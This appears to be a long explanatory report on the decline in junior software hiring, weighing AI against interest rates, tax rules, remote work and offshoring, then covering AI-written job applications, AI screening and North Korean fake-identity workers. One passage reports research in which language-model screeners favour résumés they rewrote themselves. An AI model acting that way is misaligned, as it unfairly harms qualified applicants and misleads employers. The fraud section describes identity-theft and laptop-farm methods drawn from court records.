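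Workers in occupations exposed to AI usually have a much lower risk than others. From early 2022 that advantage shrank quickly, and in some quarters since 2023 it has disappeared. The risk in exposed occupations levelled off after ChatGPT's release, but it should have kept rising if AI were the cause. Copilot, which went on general sale in June 2022, might explain an early rise among programmers, but the same rise occurred among office staff, engineers and lawyers, who didn't use it.

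Frank and colleagues then added interest rates to their analysis. Without rates, AI exposure appeared to have a large effect after November 2022. When they let exposed occupations react differently to the Federal Reserve's rate, that effect was no longer statistically significant. This conflicts with the Stanford finding on interest rates, probably because the methods differ. The Stanford team took each occupation's sensitivity to rates from older research, while Frank and colleagues estimated it from the same years they were trying to explain. Rates rose steeply in 2022 and 2023, just as AI tools were spreading, so a regression can easily attribute the effect of one to the other.

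Insurance claims also miss most graduates who have never had a job, because they usually can't claim. This matters because payroll data link the gap to fewer hires, with no rise in departures. Frank and colleagues therefore used 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. People who graduated from 2021 onwards entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates, and the difference appeared months before ChatGPT for some classes and up to a year before for others.

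Their third source is a collection of university syllabuses. After ChatGPT's release, graduates whose courses covered more of the material that language models handle well found their first job sooner, and earned more in it if the job was highly exposed to AI. This fits poorly with the theory that AI has devalued what graduates learn from books. However, the analysis includes only people who found a job within three years, so it leaves out the graduates who fared worst.

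Unemployment risk in computer and mathematical occupations did rise after ChatGPT's release in a few states, including California and Washington, which are home to many of the largest software employers. Frank and colleagues say that timing alone can't rule out AI as a cause there. Their data on new jobs also end in December 2024, before coding agents came into wide use, and evidence that the trouble began in 2022 doesn't explain why it has continued.

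### The tax on developers' salaries

Until 2022, a US company could deduct the cost of developing software, which is mostly salaries, from its income in the year it spent the money. A tax law passed in 2017 required companies, starting in 2022, to spread the deduction over five years for work done in the United States and 15 years for work done abroad. The rule is known as section 174, after its place in the tax code.

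Suppose a startup earns $1 million and spends all of it on developers. Under the old rule, it had no taxable profit and paid no tax. Under the new one, it could deduct only a tenth of the cost in the first year, because the rule treated spending as starting halfway through the year. It would owe 21% tax on the remaining $900,000, or $189,000. The extra tax shrank as deductions from earlier years accumulated, so it fell hardest on young companies and those whose spending was growing.

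This would be a good reason to hire fewer developers in 2022 and 2023, but Crane and Soto found little research on whether companies did so, and the two studies they cite disagree. One found that the law reduced research spending. The other, which covered more firms and a longer period, found no fall in companies' own research and a rise in the research they bought from others.

The payroll study again finds that the gap remains when technology firms and computer occupations are excluded, but this check can't show whether the tax explains the decline among developers. A better argument against the tax explanation is that the tax treated beginners' and senior developers' salaries the same way. It could have caused a general hiring freeze, which shrinks the youngest group first, but it gave employers no reason to prefer experienced people.

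Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic work in July 2025, for tax years starting in 2025 or later, but kept the 15-year rule for foreign work. If the tax had been the main obstacle, hiring of young developers should have picked up afterwards. Software adverts have risen since, but the recovery began in May, before the law passed, and most of the additional adverts were for senior developers. Employment of young workers in AI-exposed jobs of all kinds was still falling a year later.

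### Remote work

Beginners learn by watching colleagues and asking them questions, and both are harder from home. Emanuel and colleagues found that software engineers who sat near their teammates received 18.3% more feedback on their code, and that the youngest and newest engineers gained the most. Supervising beginners remotely also takes more effort. If working from home makes beginners slower to train, employers will prefer people who already know the job.

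In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) ask whether studies of AI have mistaken this effect for an effect of AI. They used 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job adverts from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. They scored each occupation for AI exposure and for remote work, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

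Taken separately, both scores predict the same thing. An occupation whose score is two standard deviations higher had a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025, whichever score they used. A short calculation shows how this could happen even if only one of them mattered. Suppose the true change in the junior share is

change = a × AI exposure + b × remote work

with both scores on the same scale. A regression that includes only AI exposure will then produce roughly a + 0.77b, because exposed jobs also tend to be remote ones. If AI has no effect (a = 0) and remote work lowers the junior share by 5 points (b = −5), the regression still appears to show that AI lowers it by 3.9 points. If the effects are the other way round, a regression on remote work alone is wrong by the same amount.

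Lambert and Schindler addressed this by including both scores. The effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often statistically indistinguishable from zero. They also found that firms and regions that had advertised more remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 hired a smaller share of juniors in 2023 to 2025 than others with a similar mix of occupations. The companies that offered remote work may also have been those that expanded most in the boom, so this test doesn't fully separate the effect of remote work from that of the boom.

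Others have reached similar conclusions with different data. Economists at the New York Fed estimate that remote work accounts for about 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since the pandemic, after allowing for AI exposure (Axios, *The career ladder's disappearing rung*, 2026). Temple University economist Joshua Mask found that new workers in jobs suited to remote work earn less than those in other occupations, and found no consistent harm from AI exposure (Temple University, 2026).

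Rodgers and Kassens, by contrast, attribute about a third of the rise in unemployment among 18 to 24-year-olds to growing demand for AI skills, according to Higher Ed Dive. This share cannot be added to the 64%, which covers young graduates, because it covers the whole age group, most of whom have no degree.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues got a different result when they applied Lambert and Schindler's remote-work scores to their payroll records, with the 18-point estimate falling only to 15. When they copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. Remote work also doesn't obviously explain why, among jobs that people can't do from home, employment of young workers grew more slowly in those more exposed to AI, such as bank teller and receptionist.

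The disagreement may come from the data, since one study uses payrolls and age while the other uses online profiles and seniority levels. Either way, the results depend on occupations whose scores for AI exposure and remote work differ. Therapists and lawyers can work remotely and have relatively low AI exposure, while bank tellers have high exposure and can't easily work remotely. Software developers rank near the top on both. A regression can estimate the separate effects of AI and remote work across the economy, but applying those estimates to developers assumes that they respond as tellers and therapists do.

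The two explanations, remote work and AI, may also be connected. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the economist David Deming argues that the pandemic broke junior office jobs into separate written tasks, which a machine could then take over. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that firms with more remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI. If so, a regression that includes both may attribute some of AI's effect to remote work.

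### Pandemic schooling, and why 18 points becomes 9

People who were 22 to 25 in 2026 spent part of school or university in lockdown. If they learned less, employers might hire fewer of them, and the effect would be greatest in jobs that require a degree, which are also the jobs most exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by controlling for each occupation's share of workers with a college degree. It is the control that weakens their result most:

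| Controls included | Estimated fall, most exposed fifth relative to least exposed (ages 22 to 25) |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 points |
| Interest-rate sensitivity | 17.8 points |
| Remote work | 15.2 points |
| College share | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points |

An invented example shows how a control can halve an estimate. Suppose nine in ten exposed jobs require a degree and one in ten less exposed jobs does, and employment of young workers changes as follows:

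| | Exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree required | −12% | −3% | 9 points |
| No degree required | −1% | +8% | 9 points |
| Average of all jobs | −10.9% | +6.9% | about 18 points |

Among jobs with the same degree requirement, exposed ones did 9 points worse. The overall gap is twice as large because most exposed jobs require a degree, and jobs that require a degree did 11 points worse than the rest, whether or not they were exposed.

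Whether 18 or 9 is the better estimate depends on why those jobs did worse. If AI is good at what universities teach, it would hurt occupations with many graduates. Controlling for college share would then remove part of AI's effect, and the larger figure would be closer to the truth. If something else hurt young graduates, such as poor schooling during the pandemic, controlling for college share correctly removes that effect, and the smaller figure is better. The payroll records can't show which explanation is right, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two figures as the ends of a range.

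The evidence is weaker than that range suggests. The 9-point estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 19 points to a rise of about 1. With all three controls, the estimate is no longer statistically significant. In the sample of firms behind the study's headline figure, which starts in 2021, adding the college control reduces the estimate from 19 points to 6, which isn't significant either.

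It is also harder to find a comparison group for developers than for most workers, because there are no graduate jobs with very low exposure to AI. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has a college share above 35%. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked only at occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, employment fell overall, and the more and less exposed occupations differed less than in the main results. This suggests that something hurt graduate jobs in general.

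Poor schooling is unlikely to explain all of the decline, though. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, the jobs most exposed to AI shrank while the least exposed grew. The gap also appeared among workers up to the age of 30, many of whom had left school before the pandemic.

### Hiring abroad

If a job can be done remotely, a company can also give it to someone in Poland or India at a lower salary. Routine coding is easier to send abroad than decisions about what to build, so offshoring could reduce demand for American beginners without reducing demand for senior developers.

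Offshoring is the least tested explanation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues address it only indirectly, through the same comparison they used for remote work. Jobs that can't be done remotely are also hard to move abroad, and even among those jobs, young workers' employment grew more slowly where AI exposure was higher. That tells us little about developers, whose work is easy to move. The tax rules would have discouraged offshoring, since a company had to wait 15 years to deduct the full cost of foreign development but only five for domestic work. Payroll records from US employers don't show whether a job that an American beginner didn't get was filled by a beginner abroad, replaced by a language model or left unfilled.

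### Programmers compared with their own industries

Several of the rival explanations, including the end of the boom and higher interest rates, should affect whole industries. If a software company cuts back because borrowing is expensive, it should need fewer salespeople and accountants as well as programmers. Crane and Soto therefore looked for something that affected only programmers.

They tracked employment in occupations where programming is an important skill, using the Current Population Survey, which is large enough for this because it counts programmers of every age. Employment in these occupations grew by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT and about 1% a year afterwards. They then calculated how fast it would have grown if every industry had kept the same proportion of programmers on its staff. For example, if 60% of programmers worked in an industry that shrank by 1% and 40% in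 one that grew by 2%, the expected change would be 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 2 = +0.2%. If the number of programmers actually fell by 2.8%, the 3-point gap would be specific to the occupation.

In the real data, this occupation-specific change slowed growth by a further 3.2 percentage points a year after November 2022. The slowdown was almost as large, at 3.0 points, in industries with few programmers, where the technology slump and the tax change should have mattered less. The fifth of jobs least exposed to AI had no comparable slowdown. Over three years, 3 points a year adds up to around 500,000 programming jobs, but Crane and Soto caution against treating this as the number of jobs AI has eliminated. Many of the people affected will have found other work, and some may still write code under another job title.

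Programmers were already falling behind their industries by about 1 point a year before ChatGPT, and the 3.2 points are in addition to that. The timing is also unclear. The gap widened noticeably only in mid-2024, which would fit a slow response to better tools, but a statistical test for sudden changes finds one in June 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The result also depends on who counts as a programmer. When Crane and Soto made the group a quarter larger or smaller, about half of the estimates lost statistical significance, although nearly all still pointed to a slowdown.

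This is probably the best evidence that the slowdown in software jobs is more than a slump in the technology industry. It doesn't separate the effect of AI from the effects of remote work, hiring abroad or the tax rule, all of which affect programmers more than their colleagues in sales. It also covers all ages, so it can't explain why beginners fared worst.

### Companies that adopt AI and companies that don't

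Exposure scores measure what AI could do in an occupation, so they are the same for a company that uses AI heavily and one that has banned it. Several researchers have instead tried to find out which employers use AI and what happened to their staff.

Hosseini and Lichtinger used data on nearly 285,000 US firms to identify those that had advertised for someone to integrate generative AI into their work. They found that junior employment fell at these companies compared with others because they hired fewer juniors, and found no increase in departures or faster promotion out of junior jobs. Job adverts are an imperfect measure of AI adoption, though. A company that advertises for an AI specialist is already looking for experienced staff and may be reorganising in other ways. A company whose developers all use coding agents counts as a non-adopter if it never advertised for a specialist.

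Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, reached the opposite result using data on company spending. Ramp, where two of the three work, provides company payment cards and pays bills for businesses, so it can see when a customer starts buying AI tools. They matched these payments with staff records from Revelio Labs for 21,559 US firms. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. They sorted adopters by spending per employee, called the top third heavy spenders, and compared each adopter with firms that would later spend at a similar level but hadn't started yet.

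| | Light spenders | Heavy spenders |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 3,969 | 1,664 |
| Average number of employees before adoption | 193 | 27 |
| AI spending per employee per month | $2.78 | $33.67 |
| Change in all staff over two years | none detected | +10.2% |
| Change in entry-level staff | none detected | +12.0% |
| Change in entry-level engineers | none detected | about +6% |

The average heavy spender had about ten entry-level employees, so a 12% rise is roughly one extra person. Even so, it contrasts with the fall that Hosseini and Lichtinger found using the same Revelio seniority levels.

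Most of the disagreement probably comes from which firms adopt AI and why. Firms that spent heavily on AI had typically grown 8.9% in the year before adopting it, compared with 1.6% for firms that never did. About a third of all adopters had venture capital, compared with a tenth of non-adopters, and Ramp's *Companies hire more after AI adoption* notes that a company's funders predict its use of AI better than its industry does. A startup that has just raised money will often buy software and hire people in the same few months, and it would have hired them without the software.

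Comparing early adopters with later ones reduces this problem, since both eventually chose to buy AI, but it doesn't remove it. Kharazian and colleagues checked eleven months before adoption, and in three of them heavy spenders' total staff numbers already differed significantly from those of later adopters. Chance alone would usually produce a significant difference in none or one of those months. Firms may also decide when to buy AI based on when they plan to grow.

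Companies that adopt AI can also grow at the expense of others. Suppose two rivals have 100 employees each, and one adopts AI, wins customers from the other and grows to 110 while the other shrinks to 90. The adopter is now 22% larger than its rival, but the two still employ 200 people in total. Kharazian and colleagues say their results counter predictions of broad job loss, and Ramp's summary advises young people to choose employers that use AI. The evidence supports the advice better than the claim about job loss, because joining a growing company is sensible whatever made it grow.

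Evidence from Denmark covers ordinary employers better. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) asked Danish workers whether they used AI chatbots and linked their answers to official employment records. According to Lambert and Schindler, the study found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. Iscenko and Curto Millet add that workplaces that adopted AI didn't create or destroy more jobs than others. Employment of young workers did fall in Denmark, but the comparison between workplaces suggested that AI wasn't the cause. Frank and colleagues cite a second wave of the research, in which almost everyone in workplaces that encouraged chatbots used them and earnings still hadn't changed.

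This is the most careful evidence against an early effect of AI, because it rests on reported use and official records. But it covers chatbots, which do less of a programmer's job than agents do, and there could have been a loss in one occupation even though the average across many was near zero.

British evidence is closer to the American payroll results. According to Lambert and Schindler, Klein Teeselink (2025) found that highly exposed firms reduced employment, with the cuts concentrated in junior positions. Unlike the Danish study, this one infers exposure from the jobs a firm's employees do, without observing whether the firm uses AI, so Lambert and Schindler's objection about remote work fully applies.

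### What each comparison can separate

| Comparison | What it can separate from AI | What it can't separate from AI |
|---|---|---|
| More and less exposed occupations, by age | Anything that affects all young workers equally, or everyone in an occupation equally | Remote work, schooling and other changes that affect young graduates |
| The same comparison with controls | Influences that the control measures well | Influences that AI works through, such as the value of a degree |
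| Before and after ChatGPT | Fixed differences between groups | Anything else that changed in 2022, and the gradual improvement of AI tools |
| Programmers and their industries | Slumps that affect a whole industry | The tax rule, remote work and hiring abroad |
| Early and late adopters | Differences between companies that never buy AI and those that do | The reasons a company adopts when it does, and customers won from rivals |
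| Danish workplaces that do and don't encourage AI | Shocks shared by all employers | Effects that reach employers who don't use AI |

All of these comparisons measure differences between groups, so they miss any effect that AI has on both groups. Crane and Soto point out that a company expecting AI to do more of its coding soon may stop hiring now, even if its current tools have saved it nothing. If companies that don't use AI are holding off for the same reason, they will look no different from those that do. The little direct evidence on this is mildly reassuring. Frank and colleagues cite an experiment in which employers who saw evidence of what AI could do raised their estimates of how much office work it could automate, but didn't change their hiring plans.

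## Why do résumés and cover letters tell employers less than they did?

Employers that still want a junior developer know the applicants only from a few pages of writing. A tailored application used to help them choose, because writing one took time and some understanding of the job. A language model can now write one in seconds, and in the cases researchers can observe, employers have started to give tailored applications less weight.

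### How a signal works, and how it stops working

The economist Michael Spence set out the theory of signalling in 1973. A signal is something an applicant does that tells an employer about ability, because it is harder for weaker applicants to do. It sorts applicants only while its cost is worth paying for the able and not for the rest:

cost to an able applicant < gain from sending the signal < cost to a weaker applicant

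Suppose tailoring an application to discuss the company's product raises the applicant's chance of getting the job by 1 percentage point. If the job is worth $10,000 to the applicant, the tailoring is worth $100. An able developer can understand the product and write about it in two hours, while a weaker one needs six. Both value their time at $30 an hour.

| | Able developer | Weaker developer |
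|---|---|---|
| Gain from a tailored application | $100 | $100 |
| Cost of writing it by hand | $60 | $180 |
| Gain minus cost | +$40 | −$80 |
| Cost when AI writes it in a minute | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Gain minus cost | +$99.50 | +$99.50 |

Without AI, only able developers send tailored applications. If 20 of 100 applicants are able, the employer receives 20 tailored applications, and any five of those applicants it interviews will be able. The letters help the employer because only able developers write them, even if it doesn't care about the letters themselves.

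With AI, every applicant sends a tailored application. The employer receives 100 of them, and if it picks five at random, it interviews one able developer on average. It will stop rewarding tailoring, so the $100 gain from tailoring shrinks. But applicants have little reason to go back to generic letters, because a tailored application costs 50 cents and is worth sending if it raises the chance of a job by more than 0.005 percentage points.

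AI can make tailored applications useless for telling able developers from weaker ones, even if they still cost the weaker ones more to write. If AI cut writing time by only two thirds, the able developer's cost would fall to $20 and the weaker one's to $60. Both costs are below $100, so both developers would send a tailored application.

### Freelance coding jobs before and after ChatGPT

The best evidence comes from Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short jobs and workers reply with a price and a written proposal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. They used a language model to score proposals from 0 to 18, mostly on whether the worker had understood the job. Text that a worker had copied from an earlier proposal did not count as tailored.

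| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.16 | 7.50 |
| Price cut that helped a worker as much as a proposal one standard deviation better | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Did a higher score predict that the worker would finish the job with five stars? | Yes | No |

The jobs were priced between $30 and $250, so $25.67 was a large premium. It fell by 42%, seemingly because scores stopped reflecting effort. Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on a proposal got higher scores and did better work if hired. Among proposals from the website's own AI tool, those that took longer scored lower. The tool broke the link between scores and effort even though it could save workers very little time, since the average proposal had only ever taken about a minute and a half.

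Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which written proposals carry no information. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Ratings and other visible details explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. Able workers also tended to charge more, so cheaper, less able workers won more jobs. Wages fell 5%, which roughly made up for employers' losses from hiring less able workers.

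The 19% comes from a simulation, and proposals in the real market still carried some information in 2024. Workers there also completed jobs at 99% of the earlier rate, which suggests that the actual damage was smaller than simulated.

In *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025, revised November 2026), Cui, Dias and Ye studied the same website's release of an AI tool on 19 April 2023. Their data cover 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs over eight months. Only members on certain paid plans could use the tool, so they could compare workers with and without it. Using the tool raised the match between a letter and the job description by 1.3 standard deviations, and people who had written generic letters gained most.

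After the release, the link between a well-matched letter and a reply from the employer weakened by 52% overall, by 70% for letters from the tool and by 36% for other letters. Employers couldn't tell which letters came from the tool, so people who wrote their own seem to have lost some of the credit for doing so. Some of the letters not from the tool may have been written with ChatGPT, though, which the data would not show.

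Employers gave 22% more weight to a worker's reputation score, which summarises past jobs and reviews on the website. That helps established workers and hurts newcomers. Cui and colleagues found no change in the overall number of hires, in wages or in how many jobs workers completed. The change in who gets hired that Galdin and Silbert simulated could still have happened, but there was no sign of a large loss in the first five months.

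### Cover letters for graduate jobs

Freelance jobs last hours or days, but most graduates want permanent ones. *Labor Market Signals*, by Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, describes an experiment closer to what graduates face. In it, 137 Dutch university students who were about to graduate and looking for work each had an hour to write a cover letter for an entry-level job at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. Half could use ChatGPT. Recruiters from the four companies graded the letters without knowing about the two groups.

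ChatGPT improved the letters by about 0.2 standard deviations, and weaker applicants gained the most, but it didn't make recruiters more likely to offer an interview. Recruiters cared most about motivation and clarity. ChatGPT improved the paragraphs on motivation very little, and although it cut language errors by 39%, its longer words made the letters harder to read.

The students used GPT-3.5, which was already dated in 2024, and a sample of 137 could be too small to detect a modest effect on interviews. Current models may write more convincingly about motivation, which would remove one of the last useful differences between applicants' letters. In a second experiment, 401 recruiters guessed whether applicants had used AI and did no better than chance.

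### When writing help gets the right people hired

An experiment on a different freelance website before ChatGPT's release suggested that writing help does no harm. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2025) found that employers hired people who had help with their résumés 8% more often and paid them 10% more. In June and July 2021, the website randomly gave half of 480,948 new job seekers a tool that suggested corrections to spelling, grammar and style, according to an earlier draft (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023). When the jobs ended, employers privately rated workers in both groups at about 8.84 out of 10.

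Employers were not disappointed by the people who wrote well only because of the tool, as they should have been if good writing signalled ability. The researchers conclude that clear writing mainly helps employers see abilities that an applicant already has. Fewer than one in five of these job seekers came from English-speaking countries, and such a tool should help capable programmers who write poor English.

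The result is weaker evidence about today's tools, because the 2021 software only corrected what applicants had written and couldn't invent experience. The experiment also can't show how many of the extra hires displaced applicants without the tool. The advantage might shrink if everyone had the tool.

In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright (2026) explain that AI can make applications more or less informative, depending on whether it helps able people more than others. Suppose an expert's letter scores 7 and a novice's scores 4. If AI adds 1 point to the expert's letter and 3 to the novice's, the gap shrinks from 3 points to 1. If it adds 3 to the expert's and 1 to the novice's, the gap grows to 5, and the employer can tell them apart more easily.

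In 2023, Cowgill and colleagues tested how writers' access to ChatGPT affected evaluators' judgments, using 343 writers and 801 evaluators. About half of each group worked on job applications, and the rest on startup pitches. Access to ChatGPT increased evaluators' errors by 4% to 9% on average. It reduced errors about writers from countries where English isn't the main language, because the experts among them gained more than the novices. The researchers suggest that these experts knew their field's vocabulary and could use it to direct the chatbot.

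### Exaggeration and invention

Of these studies, the same experiment comes closest to testing exaggeration. Each applicant had worked in either data science or management consulting but wrote letters for both and was told to sound like an expert in each. Half of the letters therefore implied experience the writer lacked. Evaluators who had hired people in the letter's field estimated how likely it was that the writer had worked in it.

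Evaluators were poor at telling who had the experience. Across the whole experiment, including the startup pitches, they put the chance that a person had it above 60% for 36% of those who did and 32% of those who didn't. AI made their judgments slightly less accurate. After reading pitches by people with access to ChatGPT, evaluators were 6% to 9% more interested in other evidence, such as a background check. However, the researchers told people to bluff, so the experiment can't show how many real applicants would.

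AI could make bluffing more common because a model can now supply the knowledge an applicant once needed to make a false claim sound plausible. To test AI screening, *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to turn 14 Indian job adverts into lists of qualifications and write a résumé to match each one. The résumé for a backend software engineer listed three years of experience in the Go programming language and all three required skills. An applicant could use a model in the same way for any vacancy.

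Some false claims may be accidental. Cui and colleagues found that workers sent most AI-written letters with little or no editing, so an applicant may claim a skill in a sentence they never read.

Little is known about how much exaggeration has increased. The studies of Freelancer.com measure how well a letter fits the job, not whether it is true. Background checks can't settle the question either, because employers usually order them only for people they are about to hire. A good measure would verify the same kinds of claims for a random sample of all applicants, including rejected ones, for years before and after 2022. Without one, a recruiter who sees more suspicious résumés can't tell whether a larger share of applicants are lying or there are simply more applicants. Separately, some applicants may not be real people.

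### AI-written job adverts

Job adverts carry signals too, since applicants can assume that an employer who posts a long, specific one has thought about the job and means to fill it. *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (Wiles and Horton, 2025) tested what happens when AI writes the advert. An earlier version of the paper, *More, but Worse* (Wiles and Horton, 2024), reports that the experiment covered 181,962 new employers on a freelance website in June and July 2023. The website offered a random group of them a first draft written by a language model, based on a sentence or two from the employer.

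Employers with this offer were 19% more likely to post a job and spent 44% less time writing it. But their adverts were 15% less likely to lead to a hire, so the website's extra adverts produced no additional hires (1.19 × 0.85 ≈ 1.01). Wiles and Horton estimate that job seekers' losses from each advert were six times as large as the employer's saving in time.

MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts* gives two reasons. Some of the extra adverts came from employers who only wanted to see who was available. The AI drafts were also vaguer. Where an employer might have asked for four years of Python, the AI wrote that the job needed an experienced go-getter with a background in software. The experiment supports the worry that AI leads employers to advertise jobs they don't much intend to fill, at least among people posting their first freelance job.

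### More applications for each vacancy

Coding jobs on Freelancer.com received an average of 28.9 applications each before ChatGPT and 62.7 afterwards. Employers posted about 1,440 jobs a month before and 1,380 after, so a shortage of jobs can't explain the increase. Applications per worker rose by less than a quarter, so most of the growth came from more people applying. The share of applications from workers who had never won a job on the website rose from 12.5% to 20.7%. Galdin and Silbert estimate that employers considered about 12 applications per job before ChatGPT and 17 afterwards, so a typical application became less likely to be considered.

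Figures for permanent jobs mostly come from companies that sell recruitment software, which benefit when employers feel overwhelmed. Axios (2026) reports figures from one of them, Ashby, which has also published a count for Europe, the Middle East and Africa (2026). HR Dive reports a count by Employ, and Fortune (2026) reports one by Greenhouse.

| Source | Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
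| Galdin and Silbert | Applications per freelance coding job | 28.9 (2021–2022) | 62.7 (December 2022 to July 2024) |
| Axios, vendor data from Ashby | Applications per hire | about 100 (early 2021) | about 291 (2026) |
| Ashby, vendor data | Applications per hire in Europe, the Middle East and Africa | 2021 | doubled by June 2026 |
| HR Dive, vendor data from Employ | Applications per job, several industries | 207.2 (2024) | 257.6 (2025) |
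| Fortune, vendor data from Greenhouse | Applications per job advert | not given | about 254 (2026) |

Applications per hire can rise without AI. If 1,000 people each apply for 10 jobs and there are 100 vacancies, each vacancy gets 100 applications. If half of the vacancies disappear, each remaining one gets 200. *Recruiter Productivity* (Perry, 2026) finds in Ashby's data that applications per hire tripled between 2021 and 2024, when software vacancies were also collapsing. The ratio is still about three times its 2021 level, so it seems to have levelled off while AI tools kept improving.

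AI has made applying easier. Greenhouse's chief executive, Daniel Chait, told Fortune that a job seeker can pay about $20 for a tool that applies for every job on his company's platform. In Royle (2026), *For every 10 jobs, there are 2,539 applicants*, he adds that most applicants apply to the same famous companies, so some vacancies may receive far more than the average of 254 applications. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about the software industry, quotes a startup founder in New York who received 23,000 applications in 30 days for eight jobs. A recruiter who spent two minutes on each would need 19 working weeks to read them.

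### Writing for the machine

Employers respond to these numbers by using software to read applications, which changes what applicants should write. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several language models rewrite 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI became common. After controlling for quality, they found that a model choosing between its own version and the original picked its own 67% to 82% of the time. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés.

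Those models date from the time of GPT-4o. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 500 applicants to ten jobs, including a web developer job, and nine of the models then scored the letters from 1 to 10. When the scoring model saw only the letter, letters by the most favoured model scored about one point higher than letters by the least favoured, a small model that people can run free on a laptop.

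When the scoring model was also given the résumé, the best writer's lead over the average fell from 0.45 points to 0.12. By comparison, strong and moderate candidates differed by about 2.25 points on their résumés alone. In the worst combination, in which the strong candidates used a disfavoured model and the weaker ones a favoured model, about two of 25 strong candidates lost their place. The choice of AI tool therefore matters mainly when candidates are close.

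Pagan and colleagues didn't include letters written by people, so their results don't contradict the larger penalty for human writing that Xu and colleagues found. Together, the two studies suggest that applicants gain more from using an AI tool than from choosing a particular one. Employers can weaken the incentive to use AI by telling the model to ignore who wrote a résumé or by having several models vote. These methods cut the bias against human writing by 17% to 63% in Xu and colleagues' study.

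In a survey reported by Axios, only 21% of recruiters were very confident that their systems weren't rejecting qualified people. Screening may also put people off. In *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, a field experiment with 4,562 job seekers, participation was about a quarter lower when they learned that AI would do the matching.

*Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026), a theoretical paper, examines how an employer should choose among applicants when some become much better than others at polishing their materials with little effort. The researchers found that any screening rule that comes close to the best outcome for society, even one that hires partly by lottery, must choose almost the same people as an employer who ignores the polished materials and looks only at what it can observe directly, such as credentials and work history. Employers on Freelancer.com moved in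 that direction when they gave more weight to reputation, and new developers have little work history to show them.

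## How do people with false identities get hired?

The best-documented applicants with false identities are North Korean developers who work remotely for American companies under other people's names. Sanctions stop companies from knowingly paying them, so they need a false identity to get a job. Court records describe their methods in detail, and they were doing this before ChatGPT existed. It is much harder to find out how many applicants are fake.

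### From a stolen name to a salary

A case from Nashville, Tennessee, shows the basic method. According to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*, a North Korean developer in China worked for American companies under the stolen identity of a real American, "Andrew M." The companies sent the developer's laptops to the home of Matthew Knoot, who installed software that let the developer control them from abroad. Investigators call such a home a laptop farm. The companies believed Andrew M. was working in Nashville and paid more than $250,000 in wages between July 2022 and August 2023. Most of that money appeared in tax records as the real Andrew M.'s income.

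An applicant first needs the identity of someone who can legally work in the United States. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, ran a website where developers abroad could buy or rent stolen identities, and he managed as many as 871 identities, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*. Some Americans lend their own. In November 2025 the Justice Department announced that three men in Georgia had pleaded guilty to lending theirs between September 2019 and November 2022. One of them, a serving soldier, received at least $51,397. A lent identity is particularly hard to detect because the name, the record and the person are all real.

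A developer with a false identity also needs a believable work history. According to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang of New Jersey set up companies with no staff or operations, which made developers abroad look like employees of legitimate American businesses. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) reports that developers also pay Americans to use their professional networking accounts, which often contain years of real activity. Others get hired through companies that supply contract workers. The FBI (2025) describes contract IT work as a common way in, and Erick Prince of New York used his own company to supply "certified" IT workers who he knew were abroad and using false identities.

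Some developers take the interview themselves. *Addressing the Threat of Fake Job Candidates* (Lundin, 2026) describes a software engineer hired by KnowBe4, a company that trains staff to recognise security threats. KnowBe4 interviewed him by video four times in 2024, and his face matched the photo on his application because he had altered the photo. His background check came back clean because he was using a real American's stolen identity. KnowBe4 found out only when he logged in to his new laptop and began loading malware, which set off alerts. He was online for 25 minutes and took no data.

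Some employers also ask for a drug test or fingerprints, which someone has to provide in person. Two of the men in the Georgia case took drug tests for developers abroad. Once the laptop arrives at the accomplice's home, the developer starts work and gets paid. The FBI estimates that the North Korean government takes 85% to 90% of the wages.

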